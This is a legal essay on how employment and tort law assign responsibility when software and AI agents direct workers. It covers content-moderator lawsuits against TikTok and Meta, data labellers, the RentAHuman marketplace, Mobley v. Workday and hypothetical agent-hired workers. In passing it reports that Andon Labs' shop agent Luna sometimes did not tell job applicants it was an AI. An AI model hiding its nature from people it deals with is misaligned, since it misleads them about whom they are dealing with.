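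Rented software is a harder case because the hirer and the contractor may both be unable to alter the code. If the hirer's contract requires the contractor to use a particular program, the hirer can still be the only one with the power to replace it. A contractor free to use any program that produces the required reports is responsible for that choice and its consequences.

*Court Greenlights TikTok Content Moderators' Lawsuit*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that the 2023 order makes it unclear how a company can have people review content without getting sued. It argues that courts would have to decide what review speed is reasonable, and that some videos will always land in the wrong queue because companies employ human reviewers partly to correct the errors of automated systems. The point about queues is right, but negligence law requires reasonable care rather than perfect sorting.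 A company that knows its sorting is unreliable can blur every video by default, which doesn't depend on the sorting. The objection is stronger against the promise that moderators could avoid child abuse material entirely, since a company that sorts videos with error-prone software can't responsibly promise that.

His concern about quotas is also fair, since a judge isn't well placed to say whether 800 videos a day is safe and 1,000 isn't. But courts already decide whether an assembly line ran dangerously fast, usually with expert evidence about what other companies in the industry considered safe.

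### No trial in the TikTok case

Both orders decided only whether the complaint could go forward. At that stage an American judge accepts properly pleaded factual allegations as true and asks whether they would support a claim. So Judge Chhabria did not decide whether the sorting was faulty, whether the firms lacked access to the code, or whether the work had made Young and Velez ill.

He later sent Velez to arbitration, as Courthouse News reports in *TikTok wins bid to force arbitration in class action over workplace harms*. Her contract with Telus required her to arbitrate disputes. TikTok hadn't signed it, but the judge reasoned that she could have sued Telus on essentially the same allegations and couldn't avoid the arbitration clause by suing only TikTok. He added that TikTok could hardly have carried out its alleged policies without "influence and control over Telus".

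Control therefore helped Velez argue that TikTok owed her a duty, but it also helped TikTok benefit from a clause in a contract it had left to someone else. If other courts follow this, a hirer could use the contractor's employment terms to protect itself without taking on an employer's duties. An outsourcing firm could make that protection a routine part of what it sells.

Young's claim continued alone. In February 2025 the judge refused to certify a class action, so Young could no longer sue on behalf of other moderators. Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Settles Mental Harm Lawsuit From Content Moderator* (2025) reports that he and TikTok reached an agreement on undisclosed terms on 8 August 2025, and that the judge then dismissed the suit.

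The 2023 order is therefore useful mainly as a guide to how a complaint can succeed. Goldman's blog lists two earlier suits by moderators, against Facebook and the outsourcing company Cognizant, that failed. Facebook had agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle a class action by American moderators, according to AP. Young and Velez worked in Tennessee and Nevada, but both sides argued under Californian law, which surprised the judge. Courts in those two states might apply different rules.

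### Facebook's moderators in Nairobi

Moderators in Kenya have gone further, claiming that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was their employer. The outsourcing firm Sama reviewed posts for Meta in Nairobi from 2019. Daniel Motaung, a South African who had worked for Sama, sued both companies in May 2022. His complaints include irregular pay, poor mental health support and obstruction of a union, as Nothias explains in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*.

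In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop moderating content and make its moderators redundant, about 260 people by their count. Forty-three of them sued in March, and the group later grew to about 185. They say the redundancies were retaliation for Motaung's lawsuit and that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

The moderators worked in SRT, a program that Meta designed. In *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court described what Meta could do through SRT, which gave each moderator one ticket after another, measured accuracy and average handling time, and tracked working hours, including time in the bathroom. Sama's managers copied the results onto payslips, where they affected pay. One moderator said she had to watch the first and last 15 seconds of each video, spend no more than 60 seconds on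 a ticket, and handle 500 to 1,000 items a day. Sama accepted that the work could be done only in SRT.

On 2 June 2023 Judge Byram Ongaya concluded that Meta was the "primary or principal" employer and Sama was its agent. He took the essential elements of employment from an English case, *Cable & Wireless v Muscat*: one side must provide paid work, the other must do it, and there must be control. He found that Meta owned the work and the "digital workspace", set the operating rules, supervised through its software and funded the wages. Sama recruited and trained people, provided the building and ran personnel matters. Kenya's Employment Act includes an employer's agents and managers in its definition of an employer, so he could hold both companies to an employer's duties.

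Missing evidence also influenced him. He had not seen the outsourcing contract, and he said that Meta had to show how it had divided the duties with its contractors. He had also struck out Meta's sworn statement, which was dated about a month after Meta filed it. His temporary orders suspended the redundancies and required Meta and Sama to provide proper medical and psychiatric care.

Ongaya's reasoning goes further than that of Chhabria, the judge in San Francisco. Chhabria asked who was responsible for one part of the work, while Ongaya treated control of the software as the main evidence about the whole employment relationship. The evidence about SRT was strong on pace, content and measurement but weaker on other parts of the job. The moderator who described the targets had insomnia and asked for day shifts in 2019. She says Sama gave her one week of them and then put her back on nights,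 and that little changed after a psychiatrist recommended day shifts in 2021. By her account, Sama decided her shifts, whereas only Meta could have changed how SRT showed her the videos.

Despite this division of power, a court could still find that Meta was an employer, since DHL lost in Spain even though its contractors managed their own staff. But the court would need evidence about who ran the moderators' working day, beyond Meta's ownership of the program.

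### What the appeal judges decided in 2024

On 20 September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal gave two judgments, which have caused some confusion because Meta lost one and won the other.

Meta lost on jurisdiction in *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), where Kenya's Court of Appeal dismissed its appeals. Meta had argued that it was a foreign company with no business in Kenya and hadn't employed anyone there. According to NTV Kenya's *Court of Appeal rules Meta can be sued in Kenyan courts*, the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, replied that Facebook has millions of Kenyan users, earns money from them and pays the country's digital service tax, and that a company can operate fully in Kenya without an office there. The case note *The Employment and Labour Relations Court Has Jurisdiction Over Foreign Companies* (2024) reports that the judges considered Meta's presence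 in Kenya and its alleged role as an employer to be questions of fact for a full hearing.

Meta won on the employer question, for now, when Kenya's Court of Appeal set aside Ongaya's entire ruling in *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024). The moderators had asked him for temporary protection until the trial, and the appeal judges thought he had in effect issued a final judgment on disputed facts. Mutemi argued that Ongaya's finding about the employer was only an observation because it wasn't among his orders, but the judges said it could still prejudice the trial.

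The judges didn't decide that Meta was not the employer, and said repeatedly that the trial court must settle the matter on evidence. The 2023 finding therefore binds nobody, although Nothias's overview still recounts it without mentioning that the judges set it aside. The moderators can still use its reasoning at trial, where a court can order the companies to produce the contract that Ongaya never saw. The contract could help the moderators by showing that Meta dictated staffing and shifts, or help Meta by showing that Sama agreed to a result and organised the rest.

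Both cases were still pending in 2026. Mediation had failed in 2023, and in March 2026 Nothias described the cases as ready to proceed to trial. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, was calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing. In *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, Muthoni reports that 30 former moderators sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings.

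Kenya's High Court has also considered the Nairobi centre in a hate speech case. Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan group, say that Facebook's algorithms spread hate speech during the Tigray war. Meta again denied that Kenyan courts could hear the case. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, explains that the court based its jurisdiction on Facebook's operation of a content review centre in Nairobi when the petitioners filed their case. Sama did the work there. A court can evidently treat a contractor's office as the client's operation when deciding whether to hear a claim, but that doesn't settle who employed the staff.

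In April 2026, Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported another round of redundancies. Sama said it had tried and failed to persuade its client to keep the work in place. Equidem, a labour rights group, accuses Meta in *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns* of cutting contractual ties to avoid accountability. If Sama is the only employer, Meta can end its relationship with a thousand people by ending one contract, and owes them nothing under employment law. Sama may have no work left to offer them.

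Kenya's legislators may settle part of the issue before the judges do. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that 35 tech workers have petitioned against a bill they say favours foreign investors over workers. The petitioners say the President announced in December 2024 that he would change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits.

### Claims that don't depend on control

A moderator who becomes ill may be able to claim benefits without proving who controlled her work. In January 2024 a labour court in Barcelona ruled that the mental illness of a man who had reviewed Facebook and Instagram posts for a contractor was a work accident. The ruling improves his social security benefits, and the court only had to decide whether the work had caused the illness. Workers' compensation in the United States works similarly. Claiming it is usually easier than suing the hirer, but it pays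 for the harm without requiring the social media company to change its software.

Bargaining with the contractor has a similar limit. Computer Weekly's *Kenyan workers win High Court appeal to take Meta to trial* reports that the outsourcing company Teleperformance agreed to let its 40,000 workers in Colombia form a union, after an investigation into conditions among TikTok's moderators. Such a union can negotiate wages and shifts with Teleperformance, but it can do little about how videos are displayed if only TikTok can change that.

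### Data labellers

Data labellers prepare the material AI systems learn from. They mark what a picture shows, write prompts and rate a system's answers. Some read violent or abusive text so that a model can learn to recognise it. A 2023 TIME investigation, cited by Computer Weekly, found that OpenAI's workers in Kenya earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour for reviewing and labelling harmful content.

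Starting at the end of 2024, American data labellers filed three lawsuits in about a month against Scale AI, a San Francisco company that supplies training data to AI developers. In two, workers made wage claims and alleged that the company had wrongly classed them as independent contractors. In the third, six people claimed that disturbing prompts and images had harmed them psychologically and that the company had provided too few safeguards. As in the TikTok case, these were allegations.

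Scale AI's arrangement differs from TikTok's on control because the same company engages the labellers and controls the platform that distributes their tasks. The usual employment tests for the wage claims therefore apply to a single company. Under an ABC test, Scale AI would struggle to show that labelling data is outside its usual business.

It is harder to decide whether the AI developer that ordered the data owes the labellers anything. Suppose a developer asks for 50,000 examples of threatening messages, explains what counts as a threat and rejects batches with too many mistakes. It has specified the result it wants, but the supplier decides how many examples one person reads in a day, whether to mix them with harmless text, and when people may stop. A labeller with a psychological injury should therefore claim against the supplier.

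The answer changes if the supplier's staff must log in to the developer's own tool, which chooses each message, times each judgement and lets nobody outside the developer filter out the worst material. The supplier may still recruit and pay the labellers, but it can no longer slow the messages or make them less disturbing. A developer that wants to leave safety to its supplier has to give the supplier control over pace and filtering, and set a quota low enough for people to use those controls.

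## AI agents that give tasks to people

In the disputes so far, a company decided to run a business on other people's labour and used software to manage those people. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and can send messages and make payments. Its user may never decide to hire anybody. For example, a user might ask an agent to find out whether a second-hand machine works, and the agent, which can't inspect the machine itself, might pay someone to go to the warehouse and check.

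RentAHuman is a marketplace where AI agents hire people. Two software engineers, Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani, launched it on 1 February 2026. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) reports that a developer connects an AI agent to the site, and the agent searches a directory of people by location, skills and hourly rate. The agent can message one person directly or post a task and choose among the applicants. The site holds the money while the person does the job. The worker then uploads proof, usually a photograph with a time or location stamp, and the site releases the payment automatically once the agent accepts the proof.

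The tasks are mostly small and sometimes odd. Semafor lists counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour, and mentions that an agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver beer after supplies ran low.

Sign-ups are a poor guide to how much work there is. Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that soon after the launch the site claimed more than 70,000 registered people, but researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. Landes also reports that a $40 parcel pickup attracted 30 applicants and remained undone. In March, Becher counted more than 590,000 registered people and 11,300 open tasks, while Tani put the number of completed jobs at about 5,500, less than one for every hundred registered people. By the summer, the platform's own count was more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*.

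Wired reporter Reece Rogers heard nothing from the agents even after he cut his rate to $5 an hour. He also found that founders of AI start-ups were steering supposedly autonomous agents to advertise their companies. Those cases need no new law, because a person who tells an agent whom to hire and what to ask for is hiring in the ordinary way.

Longer jobs may follow. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that backs RentAHuman, mentions data collection for robotics firms and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat in its profile of the company, *RentAHuman*. The company has a team of three.

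### A shop with an AI manager

The best-documented case of an AI agent managing staff comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses. It leased a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, chose the stock, set the prices, advertised for staff and interviewed applicants by telephone. It offered some applicants a job after a single call of five to 15 minutes, and didn't always tell them it was an AI unless they asked.

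In August 2026 one of those employees was dismissed after arriving late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It had issued warnings and arranged extra training, but did nothing more until staff at Andon Labs told it to look up its policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and the company's staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires (2026) quotes the company as conceding that Luna "needed a nudge from us". Luna had also advised leaving the dismissal conversation to a human. The headlines about an AI firing a person therefore overstate Luna's role.

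The staff disagree about working for Luna, the AI agent. One told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quotes others who found the experience "nauseating and disgusting".

The shop is legally simple because Andon Labs set up Luna, owns the business and signs the contracts, which makes it clear whom Luna acts for. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the company formally employs the workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. Andon Labs runs a café in Stockholm in a similar way, and its co-founder Lukas Petersson says the café has passed a Swedish labour inspection. EU data protection law applies there, so if the café's agent recommended a dismissal, a human would have to review it in more than a symbolic way. Uber's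 review in Amsterdam failed this test. The San Francisco review would probably pass, because the staff there started it themselves and knew the attendance record.

No court appears to have ruled on a case in which an AI agent did the hiring. This section applies the existing tests to an invented example, so its conclusions are predictions.

### A broken ankle in three versions

In the article *AI is hiring*, Mixon (2026), a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, asks who the employer is when an AI agent hires someone to photograph equipment in a warehouse and the worker breaks an ankle. The answer depends on how much the agent does.

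Suppose a bakery owner sees a used dough mixer for sale in a warehouse 300 miles away and tells his AI agent to find out whether it is worth buying. The agent, which he got from a developer, finds people through a marketplace like RentAHuman and pays them from the bakery's account.

1. The agent pays Dana $50 for six clear photographs of the mixer by Friday. She falls on the warehouse stairs.
2. Dana keeps her phone camera running while the agent tells her what to do. It tells her to step back so that the whole machine fits in the picture, and she steps off a loading platform.
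3. The owner has gone into dealing in used ovens and mixers. For a month the agent sends forty people to warehouses around the country, ranks them by speed every evening and stops giving work to the slowest. Dana, who is near the bottom, runs down a staircase and falls.

For the bakery owner, who set the goal, the tests would probably come out like this:

| Test | One set of photographs | Step-by-step instructions | Forty people, ranked |
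|---|---|---|---|
| Right to control | Dana is independent | Arguable, but the job lasts an hour | Dana is an employee |
| Subordination | None | Orders and checking, hardly any power to punish | Present |
| ABC test | Possibly an employee, for reasons unrelated to control | Employee | Employee |
| EU presumption | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies only if the owner sells inspections as an online service |
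| Retained control | None | Her best claim | Needed only if she is not an employee |

In the first version, the owner ordered a result, and Dana decided when to go and where to stand. Any customer may refuse to pay for blurred pictures, so the agent's refusal wouldn't be a sanction in the French sense either. The owner normally isn't liable in tort for Dana's injury, since he left the method to her and California's rule protecting hirers also applies when a self-employed contractor injures herself. If the stairs were unsafe, she may have a claim against whoever runs the warehouse.

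Under the ABC test, Dana could be the bakery's employee for an hour, unless one of California's exemptions covered the job. The owner can show that she was free from his control (part A) and that taking photographs is not part of a bakery's usual business (part B). But he must also show that she customarily runs an independent business of that kind (part C), and someone who signed up on a website for odd jobs usually doesn't. California uses the same test for workers' compensation, so if she were an employee, the bakery's insurance would have to cover her ankle injury. That seems harsh on an owner who thought he was buying six photographs, and a court might well look for a way around it.

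If the agent gives Dana step-by-step instructions, it controls how she works, but it is doubtful that this makes her an employee. Common-law judges also weigh how long the arrangement lasts, and this one lasts an hour. The German court that decided the microjobs case relied on detailed instructions together with a system that kept the man accepting work, whereas Dana accepted work only once. Under the French definition, the agent gives orders and checks on her live, but it has little power to punish her. A bad review could hurt her, though mostly through the marketplace, by making other users' agents less likely to hire her.

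She has a better claim in tort, where she doesn't need to be an employee. The owner kept control over where she stood and used it through the agent, and the instruction caused her fall. California requires these three elements for a retained-control claim. The moderators' complaint in *Young v. ByteDance* survived even though TikTok interfered less directly and never told a moderator where to stand.

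Dana still has to prove carelessness, and judges would have to choose whose conduct to examine. A person guiding her by telephone would be careless to say "step back" without checking what was behind her. If a court treats the agent's instruction as the owner's own, that comparison is enough to prove carelessness. If it looks only at the owner's conduct, he may have been perfectly careful, because he picked a well-regarded product that had never done such a thing. The first approach gives Dana the protection she would have had with a human guide. California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy fits that approach but doesn't require it, because defendants can still make the ordinary arguments about foreseeability.

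The third version looks like Glovo. The agent assigns the work, measures it and cuts people off, and a worker who turned down a distant warehouse would presumably drop in the ranking. Dana would probably be the dealer's employee under every ordinary test of employment, and if so, workers' compensation covers the ankle injury. A dealer who never thought of himself as an employer probably hasn't bought that insurance. If he hasn't, California law also lets the injured worker sue him for damages.

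Whether the EU presumption covers the forty people depends partly on what the dealer does with their photographs. The presumption applies only to digital labour platforms, which must, among other things, provide a service at a customer's request. A dealer who wants the photographs for his own stock provides no such service, however tightly he manages the forty people. If he sells inspection reports to buyers who order them on his website, he may well be a platform, and would then have to disprove employment once Dana had shown direction and control. Without the presumption, Dana could still rely on the ordinary national test.

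### The marketplace and the developer

The case that the marketplace directs and controls the workers is weak in all three versions. Judging by Becher's description, RentAHuman takes a share of each payment and holds the money, but the workers list their own rates, and the user's agent picks the person, sets the task and accepts or rejects the proof that it was done. This arrangement is closer to the Romanian taxi app that the EU Court of Justice treated as an intermediary than to Uber. The case would be stronger if the site set the prices, or if it ranked workers itself and shut out the slow ones.

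In Europe, a marketplace of this sort might count as a digital labour platform and still fall outside the presumption of employment. The Directive's drafters had in mind a single company that both organises the work and runs the software directing it. Here the marketplace organises the work but a user's agent directs it, and it isn't clear that a court could treat the user's instructions as the platform's.

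The developer who sold the agent didn't choose Dana, benefit from the photographs or have the power to cancel the job, so it meets none of the employment tests. It could be liable for a dangerous product, for example if the agent guides people around industrial buildings without any check on what is outside the camera's view. For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, EU rules treat software as a product and don't require the injured person to prove carelessness.

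### "The hiring party is not a person"

In a JURIST commentary, an Iranian lawyer who registered on RentAHuman himself argues that no contract or labour law was written for AI agents hiring people, because no legal system recognises the agent as a person. An AI agent can't be anybody's employer, but that doesn't mean Dana has no employer.

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the standard summary of American agency law, explains in a comment that a computer program is only an instrument of the person who uses it and can be neither a principal nor an agent. If the program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the user's position is the same as with any other instrument. An "AI agent" is therefore not an agent in the legal sense,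 and what it does is the user's own act.

Treating the agent as an instrument puts the bakery owner in a worse position than if he had sent a human buyer. If a human buyer hires forty people without permission, the owner can argue that the buyer exceeded his authority, but he can't argue that about an instrument. A court might still release the owner from a contract that the worker must have recognised as a mistake, such as an offer of $50,000 for six photographs. It would be less willing to do so for an ordinary job at an ordinary price, because the owner connected the agent to the marketplace and to his bank account.

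JURIST accepts that the contract has to belong to somebody, and names the developer, the account owner and the platform as candidates. In the bakery example, the account owner is the strongest candidate because he set the goal, provided the money, gets the photographs and can stop the agent.

The same commentary describes a 1986 thought experiment by the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, in which a company gradually replaces its workers and managers with machines, buys back its own shares and carries on with hardly any change in its legal status. A company with no humans can still sign a contract, buy insurance and be sued, which is somewhat reassuring for Dana, although people tell the story as a warning. At the shop in San Francisco, Luna told Sherwood News that Andon Labs Inc. fully owned the business.

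The hard case is an agent with a digital wallet and no traceable owner, which leaves Dana with an employer, or at least a hirer, whom she can't find. Marketplaces could solve most of this problem by checking who is behind each agent and giving the name to any worker who is injured or unpaid. RentAHuman sells verified accounts to the people who want work, for $9.99 a month, but verifying the hirers would protect workers more. Legislators could also make the marketplace pay whenever it can't name the user, just as a shop that won't identify its supplier is sometimes liable for a faulty product.

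### Instructions the user never saw

Even if the agent's acts are legally the owner's, the owner can object that he had no real control over Dana, because he typed one sentence, went to bed, and never saw the words "step back."

For employment status, it is mostly a bad argument that control was never exercised, since an unused right to control still counts. Chang (2026) points out in *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay in the online edition of the Stanford Law Review, that the comments in the Restatement go further. Under them, a person can be an agent even if the principal may not interfere with their professional judgement.

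The objection is stronger where liability depends on fault. JURIST notes that criminal liability generally requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, and that civil liability for harm depends on foreseeability. A generative agent can turn a broad goal into a specific unlawful instruction that its user didn't write and couldn't have predicted. In JURIST's example, a user asks an agent for everything about somebody's daily routine, and the agent splits the job into harmless-looking errands for workers who each see one fact, such as which car is parked at a certain address. This case is less troubling because the user meant to have a person watched, and the difficulty is proving it. The gap in liability arises when the user wanted something innocent. He shouldn't go to prison for what his agent then told a worker to do, but he may still owe her wages, since neither wages nor workers' compensation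 depends on fault.

Sometimes the product gives the user no control. Suppose the agent is a service on the developer's computers. The developer has written the standing instructions on how it picks, speaks to and ranks people, can change them overnight, and pays the workers from its own account. The bakery owner can only type a request and cancel it, much like somebody who orders a house survey and can call it off but doesn't direct the surveyor. In that arrangement the developer runs an inspection business that takes its orders through an AI, and the developer directs Dana.

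Many products will fall between a tool that the user configures and a service that he only orders from. The relevant facts are who wrote the instructions about handling workers, who can see and change them, and whose money pays the workers. In the third version, whether the dealer asked for the ranking or the agent ranks people for every user by default would also matter. If the ranking was a default that he couldn't switch off, there is a good case for holding both companies responsible for its effects.

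### Mobley v. Workday

A plaintiff can also sue a software company on grounds that don't require proving that it controlled the worker. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers.

Federal employment discrimination laws apply to an employer and to "any agent" of an employer. Chang explains that in July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally but allowed the claims that its software had a disproportionate effect on protected groups. She found it plausible that Workday was the employers' agent because they had delegated to it a task employers traditionally do themselves, rejecting some candidates and advancing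 others. She contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet program to sort people by date of birth and filter out everyone over forty. In that case only the employer would be liable, because the program's maker made no decisions about the applicants.

Control still matters here, but judges ask whether employers control their supplier, which is a difficult question when the employers can't see how the software scores people. Chang argues that they keep enough control because they can end the contract, reconfigure features, audit the results and override individual decisions. On that reading the requirement is rather empty, since anyone who hires an accountant or a courier firm can cancel the contract and reject bad work. Workday differs from those suppliers in the function it took over, and California's regulators have written this distinction into their rules. Since October 2025 their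 definition of an employer's agent has included anyone who exercises "a function traditionally exercised by the employer", including through automated systems.

Chang counts the judge, the regulators and Mobley's lawyers as three independent drafters who reached the same conclusion. The lawyers are hardly independent, since they represent one side and filed that complaint after the judge had ruled. The regulators' agreement is better evidence, although they also wrote after the ruling.

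Products that only recommend candidates are harder to classify. Chang would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost always follow the score, and as a toolmaker if the score is one consideration among several. He also thinks that a company that only publishes an AI model does not become an agent when an employer downloads and runs it, because the employer has delegated nothing to the company.

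The case is still far from a final decision. In May 2025 Judge Lin granted preliminary certification, which lets people over forty bring their age claims together. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the bar for preliminary certification is low, and that after the parties have exchanged evidence a court looks again, more strictly, at whether the claims belong together. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers at Wiggins Childs (2026).

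On 22 June 2026 the judge refused most of Workday's request to throw out parts of the latest complaint. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that people outside California who applied for jobs outside the state can pursue claims under Californian law, because Workday allegedly did the screening from its Californian headquarters. The plaintiffs can also pursue a claim that the software picks up indirect signs of illness, such as gaps in an employment history. The judge dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs hadn't followed the right procedure. Workday calls the allegations false and says its tools make no hiring decisions.

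The June ruling also bears on AI agents. Workday had argued that it couldn't be liable under Californian law if its customer wasn't. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the judge answered that an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discriminatory conduct. No court appears to have decided yet whether the software discriminated or whether Workday was an agent. Chang expects the question to reach summary judgment, a ruling on the evidence without a trial, within the next few years.

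This route has limited use for Dana. It doesn't make a vendor her employer, and it won't compensate her for an injured ankle or unpaid hours. It would help in the third version if the developer's service did the ranking and the ranking pushed out older or disabled workers. The developer could then be liable for the discrimination even though someone else hired her, provided that the dealer counted as an employer. A developer who sold a tool that the dealer configured himself would be closer to the maker of the spreadsheet.

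### One duty at a time

Workday's case treats hiring as a task that an employer can hand over, and makes whoever does the task answer for it. Two labour lawyers had proposed something like this for employment law as a whole. In a 2016 article on Uber and the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit, Jeremias Prassl (the same scholar as Adams-Prassl) and Martin Risak argued for a functional concept of the employer. They split the employer's role into five functions:

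- taking people on and ending the relationship
- receiving their work and what it produces
- providing the work and the pay
- managing the business internally, which includes directing how people work
- dealing with the market outside, where the business takes its risks and profits

Whoever performs a function should bear the duties that go with it, and a court need not first find one company that performs every function. On this analysis, Uber performed all five functions. TaskRabbit was a harder case because several parties shared them.

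With an AI agent, the first step of the method is to set the software aside, because a tool does not act on its own account, and identify the person or company behind each function. In the third version, that is the dealer for nearly every function. His agent takes people on, drops them and sets the pace, while he receives the photographs and keeps the profit. The marketplace only handles the money, so it might owe Dana prompt payment once the agent has accepted her pictures.

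The results differ more when the functions are split between parties. Suppose the marketplace itself ranks workers for every user and closes the accounts of those at the bottom. Dana's dealer would then owe her wages and a safe way of working, while the marketplace would owe her a fair ranking and a reason for shutting her out. Ordinary employment law tends to force a choice about who the employer is. If it is the dealer, he has to justify a ranking whose workings he can't see, and if it is nobody, Dana is owed none of these things. The law on retained control already assigns responsibility by function, since a hirer is responsible for the part of the work that only it can change.

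The duties to pay wages and to select workers fairly each attach to one function, but sick pay and protection against dismissal depend on a lasting relationship with a particular party. If Dana works for eleven dealers through one marketplace, each dealer can plausibly say it gave her too little work to owe her sick pay, and the marketplace can say it gave her no work.

The approach also leaves Dana to find out who did what, when that information is in the agent's settings and the marketplace's code. The Platform Work Directive addresses a similar problem by putting the burden of proof on the platform. A comparable rule for agents would hold the user and the marketplace jointly responsible until they showed which of them had performed the function. Both keep electronic records of every message, ranking and payment, so they could show this much more easily than she could.

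## AI agents that give tasks to other AI agents

The bakery owner's agent dealt with Dana directly. An agent can also pass work to another agent, so several instructions may go out before one reaches a person.

Employment tests don't apply to the steps where one AI agent gives a task to another. They concern how free a person is, for example whether she can refuse a job and what she loses by refusing. A dispatch agent that turns down four bookings loses no income, and nobody owes it sick pay. One agent's control over another doesn't make anybody an employer, however tight that control is. The tests apply again only when an agent gives a job to a person.

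Other questions that courts ask concern the companies, so they still work when software sends the instruction and software receives it:

- Who set the goal?
- Who could change or stop the instruction?
- Who could see it? This matters mostly for fault, since a company that could have read a warning is more careless than one that never had it.
- Who alone controlled the part that failed? The judge in *Young v. ByteDance* asked this about TikTok's review program.

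### A deadline that nobody can meet safely

Suppose a retailer's AI agent promises thirty customers their parcels by 6 pm. At 4.30 pm it books the deliveries with a logistics company's AI agent, which gives all thirty to Marta, a courier with a van. The round takes two hours at legal speeds. Marta speeds, hits a parked lorry at 5.40 pm and breaks her wrist. No human at either company saw the agents' messages.

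| Link | One company runs both agents | Two companies |
|---|---|---|
| The goal of delivery by six | The company's | The retailer's, and an ordinary thing for a customer to want |
| The booking, from agent to agent | An internal message | An order for a result, unless the logistics company couldn't refuse or change it |
| The round, from agent to Marta | The company's instruction | The logistics company's instruction |
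| Problems on the road | The company's | Belong to the company whose agent decides what Marta does next |

If the retailer delivers its own parcels and runs both agents, it is responsible for every step. It could have moved the deadline or sent a second van, and it had every message on its own computers. The message between the agents has no more legal weight than a note from the sales department to the dispatch desk, so showing which agent made the mistake does not help the retailer. If Marta is an employee, workplace accident insurance covers her. If she is self-employed, she can argue that the retailer retained control of her work, because it set both the deadline and the round. The retailer can reply that she chose to speed, which may reduce what it owes her.

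Sometimes no single message causes the harm. The sales agent may have relied on average delivery times while the dispatch agent assumed light traffic, and each assumption was reasonable on its own but not combined with the other. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, call this "diffuse causation" and say that the harm can be attributed only to the participating agents together. This does not disadvantage Marta when one company runs all the agents.

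When two companies are involved, the logistics company is normally the one with obligations to Marta. Its agent chose her and put thirty stops into one round, and only that company could have split the round between two vans. A customer who asks for a six o'clock delivery is ordering a result, not directing how Marta works. The logistics company is also responsible for the booking its agent accepted.

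The retailer's position gets worse if the contract obliges the logistics company's agent to accept every booking at once, without proposing a later time. Then only the retailer can change the deadline. The logistics company can still add vans, so much depends on whether it had any free at half past four. The retailer's position gets worse still if its agent tracks Marta's van and, when she falls behind, tells the other agent to cancel her break. The retailer is then dealing with problems on the road as DHL did, but through one more piece of software.

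Suppose instead that the logistics company's agent replies that half past six is the earliest safe time, and the retailer's agent repeats its demand for six. A court would probably treat the retailer as having received the warning, because it chose to receive its messages through software. The exchange would also be the best evidence Marta could have that the retailer was careless.

The agents may also misunderstand each other. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical company chatbot that passes on a flight request without the departure airport or cabin class. The booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Similarly, an agent could pass on "by six if you can" as "by six". The logistics company would be responsible to Marta either way, but the two companies would argue over who ultimately pays. Reid and colleagues recommend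 messages with fixed fields, so that an agent stops and asks when one is empty. A field for whether the deadline can move would have helped here.

A corporate group can also put its two agents into separate subsidiaries. Formally, this is the same as the case with two companies, but a court would have to look at which subsidiary actually set the terms, as the Spanish judges did with Santander's subsidiaries.

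### The rule on subagents

Agency law has rules for human agents who pass work on to others. Suppose a gallery owner asks a dealer to sell a painting in Tokyo, and the dealer, with the owner's permission, appoints a local colleague to do it. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), the colleague is a subagent who acts for both the dealer and the owner, and the dealer is responsible to the owner for what the colleague does.

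California's Civil Code makes a principal responsible to third persons for her agent's negligence in the business she gave him, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 2338*. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* provides that a lawfully appointed subagent represents the principal just as the original agent does, and that the original agent is not responsible to third persons for the subagent. If the colleague carelessly damages a buyer's ceiling while hanging the painting, the buyer can therefore claim from the gallery owner, who can then claim from the dealer.

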